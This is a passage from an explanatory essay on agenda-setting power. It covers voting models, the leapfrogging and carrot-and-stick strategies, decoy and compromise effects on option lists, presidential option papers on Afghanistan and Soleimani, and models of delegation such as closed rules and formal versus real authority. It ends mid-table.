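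| Package | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback (50, 46) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.0 | |
| (50, 35) | 11.2 | 11.2 | 22.0 | A and B |
| (68, 46) | 28.6 | 10.0 | 21.1 | B and C |
| (32, 67) | 28.2 | 38.9 | 20.6 | A and C |

Each proposal slightly helps two members and badly hurts the third. After three votes, all three are much further from their ideals than at the start, and the setter can keep making proposals.

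In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two points in such a space. The proof requires only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The setter can therefore reach almost any outcome, including some that every voter likes less than another available option.

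However, it is harder to move the committee away from the center than to bring it back. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller find strong forces toward the center in these voting games and expect plausible agendas to end there. In the example, the setter needed three carefully chosen votes to reach (32, 67), but a single proposal to return to (50, 46) would pass unanimously. He can keep the committee at (32, 67) only if nobody else may propose that return.

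Real groups respond to the order of votes. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with a large flying club they belonged to, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club would make the final choice by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

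Their theory concerns votes between sets of options. The three-member committee shows why the grouping matters. Suppose members first choose which set to consider, and each votes for the set that contains her favorite:

- If the first vote is between {x, y} and z, A and B choose the pair, and x then beats y.
- If it is between {y, z} and x, B and C choose the pair, and y then beats z.
- If it is between {x, z} and y, A and C choose the pair, and z then beats x.

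So the same three people choose a different winner under each agenda. Plott and Levine treated each voter as following one of several decision rules with some probability, rather than assuming that everyone votes in this simple way, and ran experiments to test the theory. They concluded that the club's decision couldn't be dismissed as an accident, but admitted they didn't yet know the limits of this kind of control.

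### Voters who look ahead

In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper published in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast asked what a setter can achieve when everyone votes strategically. They found that how an agenda is put together limits what a majority can choose.

A fourth option, w, makes the limit easier to see. Suppose every member ranks w just below z:

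| Member | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | x, y, z, w |
| B | y, z, w, x |
| C | z, w, x, y |
| Setter | w, x, y, z |

If the members are short-sighted, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and wins all three votes. The committee ends with w, although all three members would rather have kept z.

If the voters look ahead and the setter must announce his list in advance, he can get only an outcome that beats the fallback, z, or one that beats something that beats z. Only y beats z, and x beats y, so he can get x. But w loses to both z and y, so no list will get it for him. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) later gave exact conditions for the outcomes such a setter can reach. There can be fewer of these than the earlier work suggested.

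These limits assume that the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz 1987) points out that Congress and other bodies often use different procedures, and that the setter's influence grows once all the usual procedures are allowed. Suppose, for example, that voting stops as soon as a proposal passes. The setter announces w, then x, then y. The members know that y would beat z in the last vote, so they would pass x in the second to avoid y. The first vote is therefore a choice between w and x, and w passes because B and C prefer it.

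### A setter who decides as he goes

A committee chair can often wait for the result of one vote before choosing the next proposal, instead of announcing a list in advance. This gives him more flexibility, but he can no longer commit to a proposal he won't want to make when the time comes. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, find that for many kinds of decision, the flexibility is enough to get him his favorite outcome from any starting point, even when voters look ahead.

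The four-option example shows how. The table gives the final outcome for each fallback and number of rounds left.

| Current fallback | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one round left, the setter proposes his favorite among the options that a majority prefers to the fallback. With three rounds left and a fallback of z, he proposes y. If y passes, it becomes the new fallback, and the committee will end up with w after the two remaining rounds. If y fails, z remains the fallback, and the committee will end up with x. B and C prefer w to x, so they vote for y, although C ranks it last. For the same reason, they vote for x in the second round and w in the third.

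The committee has chosen an option that all three members like less than the fallback, even though everyone predicted the outcome correctly. B and C could prevent this by agreeing to reject every proposal. But the setter would then propose y in the last round, and B would be tempted to break the agreement because B prefers y to z.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. They assume a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's ranking. They prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets his favorite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable.

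The proof works backward from the last round, in which the setter can make one improvement on the fallback. In the round before, voters know that refusing will lead to that improved outcome, so he can make a proposal that leads to something he and a majority like even better. Each extra round adds another improvement. If the decision is manipulable, he can keep finding improvements until he reaches his favorite outcome.

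A small change to the setter's preferences can break the chain. In the original three-option example, suppose he likes x best but prefers z to y. If the fallback is z, he won't propose y in the last round, so the members can safely reject x and keep z. If he could commit in advance to proposing y, he would get x.

A decision is also not manipulable when the options lie on a line. With the five residents, whose ideal budgets are 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, the superintendent can move the budget from 20 to 80, but extra rounds of proposals won't get him to 90. But with three or more issues, the decision is almost always manipulable if voters care only about how far the outcome is from their ideals.

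If a package is not the setter's ideal, we can draw a flat sheet through it at right angles to the direction in which he wants to go. A small move along the sheet leaves him almost as well off, and some majority will gain from such a move unless the voters' ideals line up in an unusual way. He then tilts the move slightly toward his own ideal, so that both he and the majority gain. With only two issues, the sheet is just a line, and the middle voter may not want to move along it in either direction.

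A setter with a one-issue proposal therefore has a reason to add other issues, even ones already settled the way he likes. Money can serve the same purpose. Suppose the fallback gives A $30, B $30 and C $40, and members vote yes when they are indifferent. With one round, the setter can take C's $40 with the votes of A and B. With two rounds, everyone knows that refusing the first proposal would leave C with nothing, so C has no reason to object if the setter takes A's $30 as well. With three rounds, he takes everything. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. If the rules require unanimity, each member can keep her original share.

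These results depend on strong assumptions. The setter has to know everybody's preferences, nobody else may propose, and voters have to reason backward without mistakes. The number of rounds may also be a serious obstacle, because when voters nearly agree with one another but not with the setter, each improvement may be tiny and he may need a great many of them. The laboratory committees described earlier often refused small gains. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues cite studies showing that the chairs of congressional committees have unusual influence over policy, but this is far from showing that they get everything they want.

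The setter also needs a deadline. In the four-option example, suppose the committee can always reopen the matter. If the committee holds y and accepts x, the setter will then propose w, and B and C will vote for it. A and B prefer y to w, so they reject x and the committee stays at y. The setter thus gets y with one round, x with two, and w with three, but only y if there is no limit on rounds. He may therefore want to invent a deadline, perhaps by creating a crisis or by tying his proposal to something that can't wait, such as raising the government's debt ceiling.

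### When the order of votes doesn't matter

If one option beats each of the others head to head, a committee is safe from this kind of manipulation whatever the agenda. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) argues that the same condition helps interest groups.

In the model, a committee chooses a policy in each period and learns only about the policy it tries. Suppose that on its own it would choose policy Q in the first period and P in the next two. An interest group that favors P could push the committee to try P first, but the committee might then learn something that leads it to choose other policies in both later periods. P would be in use for one period instead of two.

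If one policy always beats all the others, the plan can't backfire. Q beat every other policy at the start, and trying P changes only what members think of P, so the second choice must be P or Q. If it is P, the group already has its two periods of P. If it is Q, the committee has tried both policies once, just as it would have without the pressure, so it chooses P in the third period.

Anesi and Yu prove a general version in which nobody can predict what the committee will learn. They conclude that every such institution is open to manipulation by agenda setters or "prone to capture" by interest groups. "Prone to capture" here means that pressure, once it succeeds, brings benefits in later periods too. The theorem doesn't show that pressure is easy to apply, so strict lobbying rules could still protect a committee that no agenda setter can manipulate.

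### One principal with private preferences

When a setter makes a series of offers to a single principal without knowing her ideal, she may refuse an offer she likes in the hope of a better one. President Obama ended one veto message by saying he would sign the bill if Congress addressed his concerns.

In Ali, Kartik and Kleiner's model, the setter can keep making offers until the principal accepts one. Suppose the fallback is 0, his ideal is 100, and hers is 60 with a probability of 80% and 40 otherwise. A short delay matters very little to either of them. He would like to start at 100 and come down to 80 if she refuses, since a principal whose ideal is 40 accepts at most 80. But if her ideal is 60, she prefers 80 to 100, so she waits, and he ends up with about 80 whichever ideal she has.

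Sellers who can't commit to a price face the same problem. If buyers expect a discount, they wait for it, and a seller facing patient buyers may have to charge close to the lowest price any of them would pay. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase.

The setter has a way out that a seller lacks, which Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call leapfrogging. He opens with an offer just under 20:

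1. If her ideal is 40, she accepts, because the offer is only about 20 away and she expects nothing but offers of 100 if she refuses.
2. If her ideal is 60, she refuses, because 100 is no further from 60 than 20 is, and she expects an offer of 100 next.
3. After a refusal, he knows that her ideal is 60. She prefers 100 to the fallback, so he has no reason to come down.

The proposer gets about 20 from one principal and 100 from the other, for a weighted average of 84. The low offer removes the principal who would have forced him to compromise later. A seller can't use a low offer this way, because every buyer would take the low price.

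Leapfrogging leaves the principal worse off on average, about 36 from her ideal compared with 24 when both accept 80. If her ideal is 40, however, she does better, because the outcome is about 20 away instead of 40.

The model can again produce very different results when her ideal can lie anywhere in a range. In one equilibrium, he starts high but compromises so quickly that she gets almost exactly her ideal, unless it is extreme. In another, he does about as well as if he could commit to a plan. Suppose his best menu would run from 70 to 100. In this second equilibrium, he first offers the fallback, which a principal whose ideal is between 0 and 35 accepts. He then starts high and comes down to 70. He can stop there because any remaining principal who wants an increase will accept it.

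The first outcome can be worse for him than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so his freedom to try again may hurt him. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner suggest that norms decide which outcome occurs. That is reasonable, but then we can't use the model to predict whether a principal's private information will protect her unless we know what both sides expect.

### Rewarding supporters and punishing opponents

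A setter who controls several separate decisions, rather than a series of votes on one, can use later decisions to reward or punish members for their earlier votes. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) shows how this can lead a legislature to unanimously pass a proposal that hurts every member.

Suppose three legislators vote on two spending bills, one after the other. Each bill taxes every legislator $100, and the setter decides who gets the $300. He keeps all $300 from the first bill. From the second, he will keep $100 and give $100 each to two legislators, giving priority to those who voted for the first bill.

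If a legislator expects the other two to vote for the first bill, her own vote can't stop it. By voting no, she would only give up a two-thirds chance of getting $100 later. All three therefore vote yes, even though nobody would have lost anything if both bills had failed. Each loses $100 on the first bill and an average of $33 on the second, while the setter collects $400.

Legislators are harder to exploit when they might cast the deciding vote. If the second bill matters as much to them as the first, the setter can guarantee their support by giving back $50 of each legislator's first tax. The legislators still lose money overall, but the setter keeps only $150 from the first bill.

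Dahm and Glazer give real examples of such punishment. When Senator James Buckley tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill, a committee rejected all his amendments but cut the projects in his own state. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House from 1903 to 1911, reportedly refused to schedule disloyal members' bills, although a later study found that he didn't consistently reward supporters or punish opponents in committee appointments. The model can explain inconsistent punishment, because a small chance of it is enough to sway a legislator who doesn't expect her vote to matter. But this makes the theory hard to test, since both frequent and rare punishments fit it.

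In the laboratory committees described earlier, members voted for costly proposals less often when the ballot was secret. But in Dahm and Glazer's model, a secret ballot isn't always enough to protect legislators. If some of them may lose their seats between the two votes, the setter can threaten to favor the newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous. He doesn't need to know who voted no, because all the returning members suffer.

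Legislators can also resist together if they expect to face more bills. In a longer version of the model, they can agree to reject every bill before the last, and to punish anyone who breaks ranks by letting the setter's next bill pass. This agreement can hold if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But in the same model they could end up approving every exploitative bill, so they have to find a way to coordinate.

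Requiring unanimity for the second bill prevents the scheme more reliably, because the setter needs every legislator's vote and can't leave anyone out. A single principal has the same protection, unless the setter controls something else she wants.

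## Lists of options: leaving out, padding and ordering

Staff who prepare a decision usually give the decision-maker several options. A choice of three may not leave her much freer than a take-it-or-leave-it offer would.

Let Y be the feasible options and S the ones the setter shows. The principal picks whatever she likes best from S and the fallback. Suppose again that her ideal budget is 50, the superintendent's is 90 and the fallback is 20, but only six budgets are feasible: 10, 30, 50, 65, 75 and 95.

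| What he shows her | What she picks |
|---|---|
| All six | 50 |
| 65, 75 and 95 | 65 |
| 75 | 75 |
| 10, 75 and 95 | 75 |
| 95 | The fallback, 20 |

He can't get a budget above 75 by offering her a list. She only picks an option she likes at least as much as the fallback, and she would have accepted any such option as a single proposal, so a list doesn't let him reach any new outcomes. Once 75 is on the list, adding another option changes the outcome only if she likes it better than 75, and every budget she likes better is worse for him.

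Counting the options on a list doesn't show how much choice it offers. The list of 10, 75 and 95 looks balanced, but it is worth no more to her than the single proposal of 75. The only budgets she would have preferred to 75 are 30, 50 and 65, and the superintendent has left out all three.

If the setter didn't know her preferences, he might include 10 and 95 so that her choice would reveal them. Even a setter who knows exactly what she wants can gain from padding the list if it stops her looking for more options or changes how she judges 75.

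### Leaving options out

Under a strict closed rule, the principal can do nothing about an omission. Most people who work from option papers can send the staff back to look again, but they may not do so.

Suppose the time and delay of a further search would be as bad for her as moving 10 points from her ideal. If she sees only 75, she may suspect that nobody looked hard, and put the chance of finding a budget of 50 at 60%. Searching would then bring her 15 points closer to her ideal on average, so it is worth doing. If she sees 10, 75 and 95, she may assume that the staff have already searched thoroughly, and put the chance at 30%. The average gain is then only 7.5 points, so she settles for 75.

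*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews 460 tests of how the makeup of a list affects product choices. It describes a 2013 finding that people are less likely to buy a product when they see it alone than when they see it with another, because a lone product makes them want to look for alternatives.

If a principal knows that her staff pad their lists, a long list shouldn't convince her that they searched hard. But she may still fail to think of the options they left out. Psychologists have found that people often don't think of what else their money could buy until someone reminds them, although some studies find no such effect.

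### Keeping the whole matter off the agenda

Gatekeeping, or showing the principal nothing, matters most when the setter would lose control of an issue by raising it. A superintendent who has to accept amendments, for example, leaves spending at 70 because the residents would amend any proposal to 50. The economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analyzed gatekeeping in 1983 for committees whose bills the full legislature can amend.

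An ordinary veto would often be better for everyone. *Gatekeeping* compares a rule that lets the first mover block a matter with one that lets the same person veto the result, and finds the gatekeeping rule inferior. Suppose the fallback is 100 and the superintendent's ideal is 90. If he opens the matter, the residents will choose 50, so he keeps it closed and spending stays at 100. If he had a veto instead, the residents could propose 80. He would accept, since 80 is as close to his ideal as 100 is, and spending would be 20 points closer to what the residents want.

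The paper then raises the question of why a body that writes its own rules would choose gatekeeping. Perhaps many never choose it, because somebody has to decide what a busy board discusses at each meeting, and whoever does that can leave things out.

A formal right to overrule a gatekeeper may not be enough to remove the gatekeeper's power. In the US House of Representatives, members can use a discharge petition to force a bill out of a committee, but they rarely do. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traces the power of committees to the whole sequence of proposing, amending and vetoing. The last stage, the conference that settles differences between the House and the Senate, is surprisingly important. A committee whose members sit on the conference gets another chance to influence a bill that the House forced out of the committee.

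In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that scholars who study only the decisions a community makes will miss a "second face" of power, which confines decisions to safe issues. Institutions and procedures can do this, but so can prevailing values and myths, which may stop anyone from raising other issues.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that this idea fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. The objection is a good one for anyone trying to measure a setter's power. An option may be missing from a list because the setter removed it or because he never thought of it, and the list looks the same either way. To tell which happened, an investigator would need earlier drafts or a record of what the principal asked for and didn't get.

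### Adding options for the principal to reject

Suppose a shopper can buy a six-pack of beer for $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, or one for $2.60 rated 70. The store then adds a third for $3.00, also rated 70. She has no reason to buy it, because the $2.60 beer is just as good and costs less. But the third beer isn't clearly worse than the $1.80 one, since it costs more but is also better. Marketing researchers call the third beer a decoy and the $2.60 beer its target.

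If people ranked the beers consistently, adding the third could never make anyone more likely to buy the second. Choice theorists call this condition regularity. In symbols, if x is on list A, and list B contains everything on A and more, then

P(x chosen from A) ≥ P(x chosen from B).

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that decoys can break this rule. They gave 153 business students choices among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and by 9.2 points on average, though students hardly ever picked the decoy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, possibly because many repeated their earlier answers.

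The most effective decoys were even worse than the target on its weak point. If the target is the cheap beer rated 50, a decoy at the same price rated 30 or 40 may make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. These decoys raised the target's share by 13 points on average. Decoys that matched the target on its weak point but were worse on its strong one, such as a beer rated 50 for $2.20, raised it by only 4 points.

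Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggested that people who aren't sure what they want pick the option they can best defend, and that beating a decoy is an easy reason to give. In a study of 372 students, Simonson told some that their choices would stay confidential. The others expected classmates to see their choices by name and perhaps ask for reasons. The table shows how many percentage points higher an option's share was when the decoy favored it than when the decoy favored its rival.

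| Option | Choices confidential | Choices open to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper beer | 16 | 33 |
| Better beer | 10 | 34 |
| More comfortable car | 30 | 48 |
| More economical car | 38 | 49 |

The two rows for each product mostly mirror each other, so the evidence comes from only two products. Still, it counts against the idea that accountability protects officials from decoys. A minister who will have to defend her choice in public may find an option especially attractive when it is listed beside a similar but obviously worse one.

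Simonson also found a compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the range. Being in the middle raised an option's share of choices by an average of 17.5 percentage points. For example, 26% of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair when it was at one end of the range, but 48% did when it was in the middle. Expecting to justify the choice made little difference to this effect.

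The added option could steer people toward the middle one even if nobody could have it. When students read about a third apartment that was unavailable, the share choosing what was now the middle apartment rose from 50% to 66%. A superintendent who wants 75 might therefore gain from listing 95, even while admitting that the district can't afford it.

Choosing the middle option can be rational, because someone who doesn't know how many functions a calculator should have may guess that the middle of the range is normal. Simonson told students the full range on the market, which should have made the list less informative. But a principal facing an unfamiliar problem may have only the setter's list to go on.

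Later work supports the compromise effect, but its size is hard to predict. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies and found that people choose an option more often, on average, when it becomes the middle one. Adding an option at the high-quality end tended to help the middle option more than adding one at the low end. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) covered 142 observations and also found that people favor middle options, but the strength of the effect varied greatly with the researchers' methods, reaching up to three times the average.

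A setter who wants an extreme option chosen can pad the list differently. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 participants, in which people chose objectively more extreme options from longer lists. A longer list often has several options near each end, so each one seems less extreme. A budget of 85 may look bold beside 40 and 60, but less so beside 80, 90 and 95.

### When decoys fail

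Most of these experiments described each product with two numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could see or taste at least part of what they were choosing, or read about it in words. The options included fruit, hotel rooms, popcorn and soft drinks, and none of the studies showed a significant gain for the target. Some decoys seemed to backfire. When people were also offered a watered-down grape drink, the share choosing the normal grape drink fell from 53% to 39%, although the drop was just short of statistical significance.

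In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, with or without a decoy that offered a 23% chance of $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share choosing the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When the same chances appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

According to Lang's review, defenders of the decoy effect replied that it requires people to notice that the decoy is inferior without finding it repulsive. A moldy orange, for example, may put people off oranges. This objection is fair for some of the 19 studies, but it can't explain every failure. Rath, in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, reports that a 2021 experiment with films met both conditions and still found no effect.

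The failures are less reassuring about option papers than about supermarkets, because an option paper is much more like the beer experiment than a bowl of fruit. It typically describes each choice by its cost, its staffing and perhaps its chance of success, often in a table. *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) extended the research on both effects from products to policies. But volunteers choosing between policies on paper don't have a minister's knowledge, advisers or time to think.

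Experience seems to help people resist decoys. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, studied 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They took pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one with better ratings, and compared their sales on days when the other wines available made one or the other look good. The effect was roughly 1 percentage point overall, and it was far smaller among frequent wine buyers than occasional ones. The researchers had to infer what was on the shelves from what customers bought, and shops may stock different wines because their customers differ, so even the 1-point estimate is uncertain.

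The studies in Lang's review also suggest that decoys and the compromise effect depend partly on whether the choice is real and whether people can decline every option. When people had to pay for what they chose, decoys worked better in one study, while the compromise effect was weaker in some studies and unchanged in another. Letting people choose nothing also weakened the compromise effect, but studies disagree about whether it makes decoys more or less effective. A principal with a tolerable fallback may therefore be harder to push toward the middle of a list.

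Padding therefore looks like a much weaker tool than omission. A decoy may sway somebody who is torn between two options, but the principal in the school example clearly prefers 50. She would choose it at once if she saw it, so the superintendent can get 75 only by leaving 50 off the list.

### What comes first

The order of a list doesn't affect the choice of a consistent principal who reads all of it, but a busy one may stop at the first option that seems good enough. Suppose she takes the first budget she prefers to the fallback. The superintendent can then show her all six budgets with 75 at the top, and she will stop before she reaches 50. He gets the same result as if he had left out the budgets she prefers to 75, and he can truthfully say he showed her everything.

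Order may also affect how well padding works. Lang cites a 2025 study in which decoys had the most effect when people saw the decoy first, the target second and the rival last. A 2022 study found a stronger compromise effect when the middle option was displayed in the middle. Each is a single study of consumers, which is too little evidence to justify designing an option paper around the findings or accusing someone of manipulation because the recommended option comes second.

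### Two lists for presidents

In the fall of 2009, President Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. Bob Woodward's book *Obama's Wars* (2010) describes how Obama's advisers drew up the options. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, proposed sending roughly 85,000 troops, 40,000, or 10,000 who would mainly train Afghan forces. He recommended 40,000. The largest option was never realistic, because the military didn't have that many troops available.

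Vice President Biden wanted a narrower mission, and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, helped work out a plan for 20,000 troops. According to Woodward, the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, didn't want to send that plan to the White House. Cartwright provided it anyway because he believed officers had a duty to give the White House advice when asked.

By November 11, Obama had four options: 85,000 troops, 40,000, a version with 30,000 to 35,000, and the plan for 20,000. He complained that this amounted to one option, since everyone agreed that two weren't feasible and the other two were variations on 40,000. Mullen replied that the military had tried to present a range, and later explained that he hadn't seen any other path. If he was right about that, leaving out weaker plans would have saved the president time. But the president had asked for alternatives,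 and it was his decision whether a smaller mission was worth the risk.

Obama eventually dictated his own terms, and on December 1 he announced 30,000 more troops, with withdrawals to begin in July 2011. The number was close to what the military wanted, but he set the date because he was looking for a way out. The lack of a well-developed smaller option probably mattered more than any compromise effect. The 85,000 option could have made 40,000 look moderate, but Obama saw through it and said so. Nobody can know whether he would have taken a smaller option if he had been given one.

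The second case shows how padding can backfire on the people who write the list. In late December 2019, Pentagon officials gave President Trump a list of possible responses to attacks by Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. *The New York Times* reported that the list included killing Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, and that the officials didn't expect Trump to choose it. According to the newspaper, the Pentagon had often offered presidents improbable options to make the others look more acceptable.

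At first the list worked as the officials expected. Trump rejected the strike on Soleimani and ordered air strikes on a militia instead. Then supporters of the militia attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and Trump chose the strike he had rejected. An American drone killed Soleimani on January 3, 2020. The *Times* described top Pentagon officials as stunned, although General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly defended the strike and argued that the risk of doing nothing was greater. If the newspaper's account is right, the officials had correctly judged what Trump wanted in December, but the option they had included was still open to him when he changed his mind.

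## When a narrowed choice serves the principal

A president who asks for options usually lacks the time or knowledge to draft them. The drafter has to find out what is feasible, what it would cost and what might go wrong, and may not bother if the president's office will rewrite the plan anyway. A principal can therefore gain by limiting her own power to change the drafter's proposals, provided the drafter's aims are close enough to hers. How close they have to be depends mostly on how much she doesn't know.

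### Why a legislature might give up amendments

The US House of Representatives sets its own rules by majority vote, yet it often lets committees bring bills under a closed rule, which stops other members from amending them. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that a closed rule gives a committee a reason to do the work of learning what a policy would achieve and to share more of what it learns.

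Their model fits on the scale used so far. The legislature's ideal budget depends on facts that nobody knows yet, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The committee can discover it by holding hearings and assigning staff, at a cost. The committee always wants a budget 10 higher than the legislature's ideal, a gap economists call its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen budget and its own ideal. If nobody investigates, the legislature does best to choose 50, and its average loss is 833.

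Suppose first that the committee investigates under an open rule. If the legislature took the committee's figure at face value, the committee would add 10. If the legislature subtracted 10 to correct for this, the committee would add 20. In equilibrium, the committee can credibly reveal only whether the legislature's ideal is below or above 30, and the legislature chooses 15 or 65 accordingly. When the ideal is exactly 30, the committee wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to mislead. The legislature's average loss is 308.

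Under a closed rule with a fallback of 50, the outcome depends on the legislature's ideal:

- Below 40, the committee proposes 10 more than the ideal. The legislature can work out its ideal from the bill, and it accepts because 50 is worse.
- Between 40 and 60, the fallback stays in place.
- Between 60 and 80, the committee proposes 90. The legislature knows only that its ideal is somewhere in that range, and it is just willing to accept.
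- Above 80, the committee again proposes 10 more than the ideal, and the legislature accepts.

In 60% of cases, the legislature ends up exactly 10 from its ideal. It would prefer to be closer, but the committee's knowledge helps it avoid most of the large mistakes it would otherwise make, and its average loss falls to 153.

The table gives the results for three levels of bias. The last two columns show the most the committee would give up to investigate, in the same units as the losses.

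| Committee's bias | Legislature's loss, open rule | Legislature's loss, closed rule | Committee would pay, open rule | Committee would pay, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 159 | 32 | 674 | 852 |
| 10 | 308 | 153 | 525 | 880 |
| 15 | 433 | 405 | 400 | 878 |

If the bias is 10 and an investigation costs 600, the committee will investigate only under the closed rule. A legislature that insisted on its right to amend would have to decide without the committee's findings, and its loss would be 833 instead of 153.

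By Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, the closed rule is at least as good for the legislature as the open rule up to a bias of about 16, whatever the investigation costs. From there to about 20, the legislature should use the closed rule only if the committee wouldn't investigate without it, and above 20 the legislature shouldn't use it at all. These limits look too strict, because the formula for the closed rule stops holding at a bias of about 17 and overstates the legislature's loss beyond that. Solving the same game for larger biases gives an equilibrium in which the closed rule beats an uninformed choice until the bias reaches 50. All these limits scale with the legislature's uncertainty, so they would halve if its ideal could lie anywhere in a range of 50 points instead of 100.

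The legislature also has to keep its promise not to amend. Once it sees a bill for 30, it knows its ideal is 20 and wants to amend the bill. A committee that expects this will act as it would under the open rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the legislature picks the rule first and can't change it, although the House votes on a bill's special rule after the committee has reported the bill. They reply that precedents, standing rules and party leaders make it hard to change procedures at the last moment. That seems reasonable for a legislature with a long history, but less so for a manager who has told her staff that she won't change their draft.

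The evidence is historical and only suggestive. In the 1970s, several sessions of Congress ended without the national energy legislation that many people wanted. The House then set up a special energy committee, gave it extra staff, and chose members who were more moderate than those on many of the usual energy committees. It also barred amendments from anyone except that committee, and a law passed. In the model's terms, the House had lowered the cost of investigating, reduced the bias, and restricted amendments. Because it did all three at once, nobody can tell how much restricting amendments contributed.

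A chamber that chooses its own rules can take away a committee's privileges, so Gilligan and Krehbiel expect those privileges to last only as long as they serve the chamber.

### The right to decide and actual control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a boss knows nothing about the possible projects and her subordinate is well informed, she keeps formal authority but he has real authority. She will approve whatever he recommends, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse.

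In their model, the boss and the subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. His favorite project gives her a share α of what she would get from her own favorite. Likewise, her favorite gives him a share β of what he would get from his. If she can overrule him, she does so whenever she is informed, and her average gain, as a share of the most she could get, is

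E + (1 − E)eα.

If she gives up that right, he chooses his favorite whenever he is informed, and otherwise follows her suggestion. Her average gain is then

eα + (1 − e)E.

For a given e, she does at least as well with the right to overrule him. But e depends on what he expects to happen to his work. If she can overrule him, his research makes no difference when she is informed, so his reward for it is proportional to 1 − E. If she can't, the reward is proportional to 1 − βE, which is larger.

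Suppose α is 80%, β is 50%, and his chance of success is proportional to his reward. The table shows her gain before subtracting the cost of her own research, on a scale where her favorite project is worth 100.

| Her chance of being informed | His chance if she can overrule him | Her gain | His chance if she can't | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80.0 | 100% | 80.0 |
| 30% | 70% | 69.2 | 85% | 72.5 |
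| 50% | 50% | 70.0 | 75% | 72.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 77.2 | 65% | 76.5 |

A boss who can overrule her subordinate does worse with a 30% chance of being informed than with none, because the subordinate puts much less effort into a proposal she may reject. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss with too many subordinates, or too little time before a deadline, loses control but gets more initiative from the people under her.

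The bias in this model is the part of her best gain that she loses when he gets his way. Aghion and Tirole show that she should keep the right to overrule him if her own chance of being informed is at least α, because she would then rather he learned nothing. In the example, where α is 80%, she should keep it even at lower chances, as long as they are above two-thirds. If her chance is 50%, she gains by giving up the right only if his favorite project is worth more than 75% as much to her as her own favorite.

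The principal's right to overrule can also make a subordinate secretive. Suppose he knows something that would make her research easier. If she can overrule him, he will share it only when β is greater than e, meaning that he would gain more from her informed choice than he expects to gain from his own research. If she can't overrule him, he has no such reason to withhold it, because her research can only help him when his own fails.

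A boss can keep some control without approving everything in advance by letting the subordinate start a project and stopping it later, at some loss, if she needs to. She will then intervene only when the project is much worse for her than the alternative, so he keeps more of his incentive to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole compare this kind of intervention to impeaching a president or taking over a badly run company.

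They offer little systematic evidence. Companies such as Du Pont and General Motors did hand decisions to their divisions, officially to encourage initiative, but a company's stated reasons for reorganizing aren't a strong test of the theory.

### A veto with the right fallback

If an expert already knows the answer, the principal doesn't need to motivate any research, but she still has to decide how much control to keep. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) builds on Wouter Dessein's 2002 finding that a principal often does better to let the expert choose freely than to ask for advice and decide for herself.

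The example with an ideal budget between 0 and 100 shows why. An expert with a bias of 10 who is free to set the budget always chooses 10 more than the principal's ideal, which gives her a loss of 100. If the principal makes the decision herself after hearing his advice, he gives her the same vague information as the committee gave under the open rule, and her average loss is 308.

| Expert's bias | Advice only | Veto, with a fallback of 50 | Free hand | Veto, with a fallback of 100 minus the bias |
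|---|---|---|---|---|
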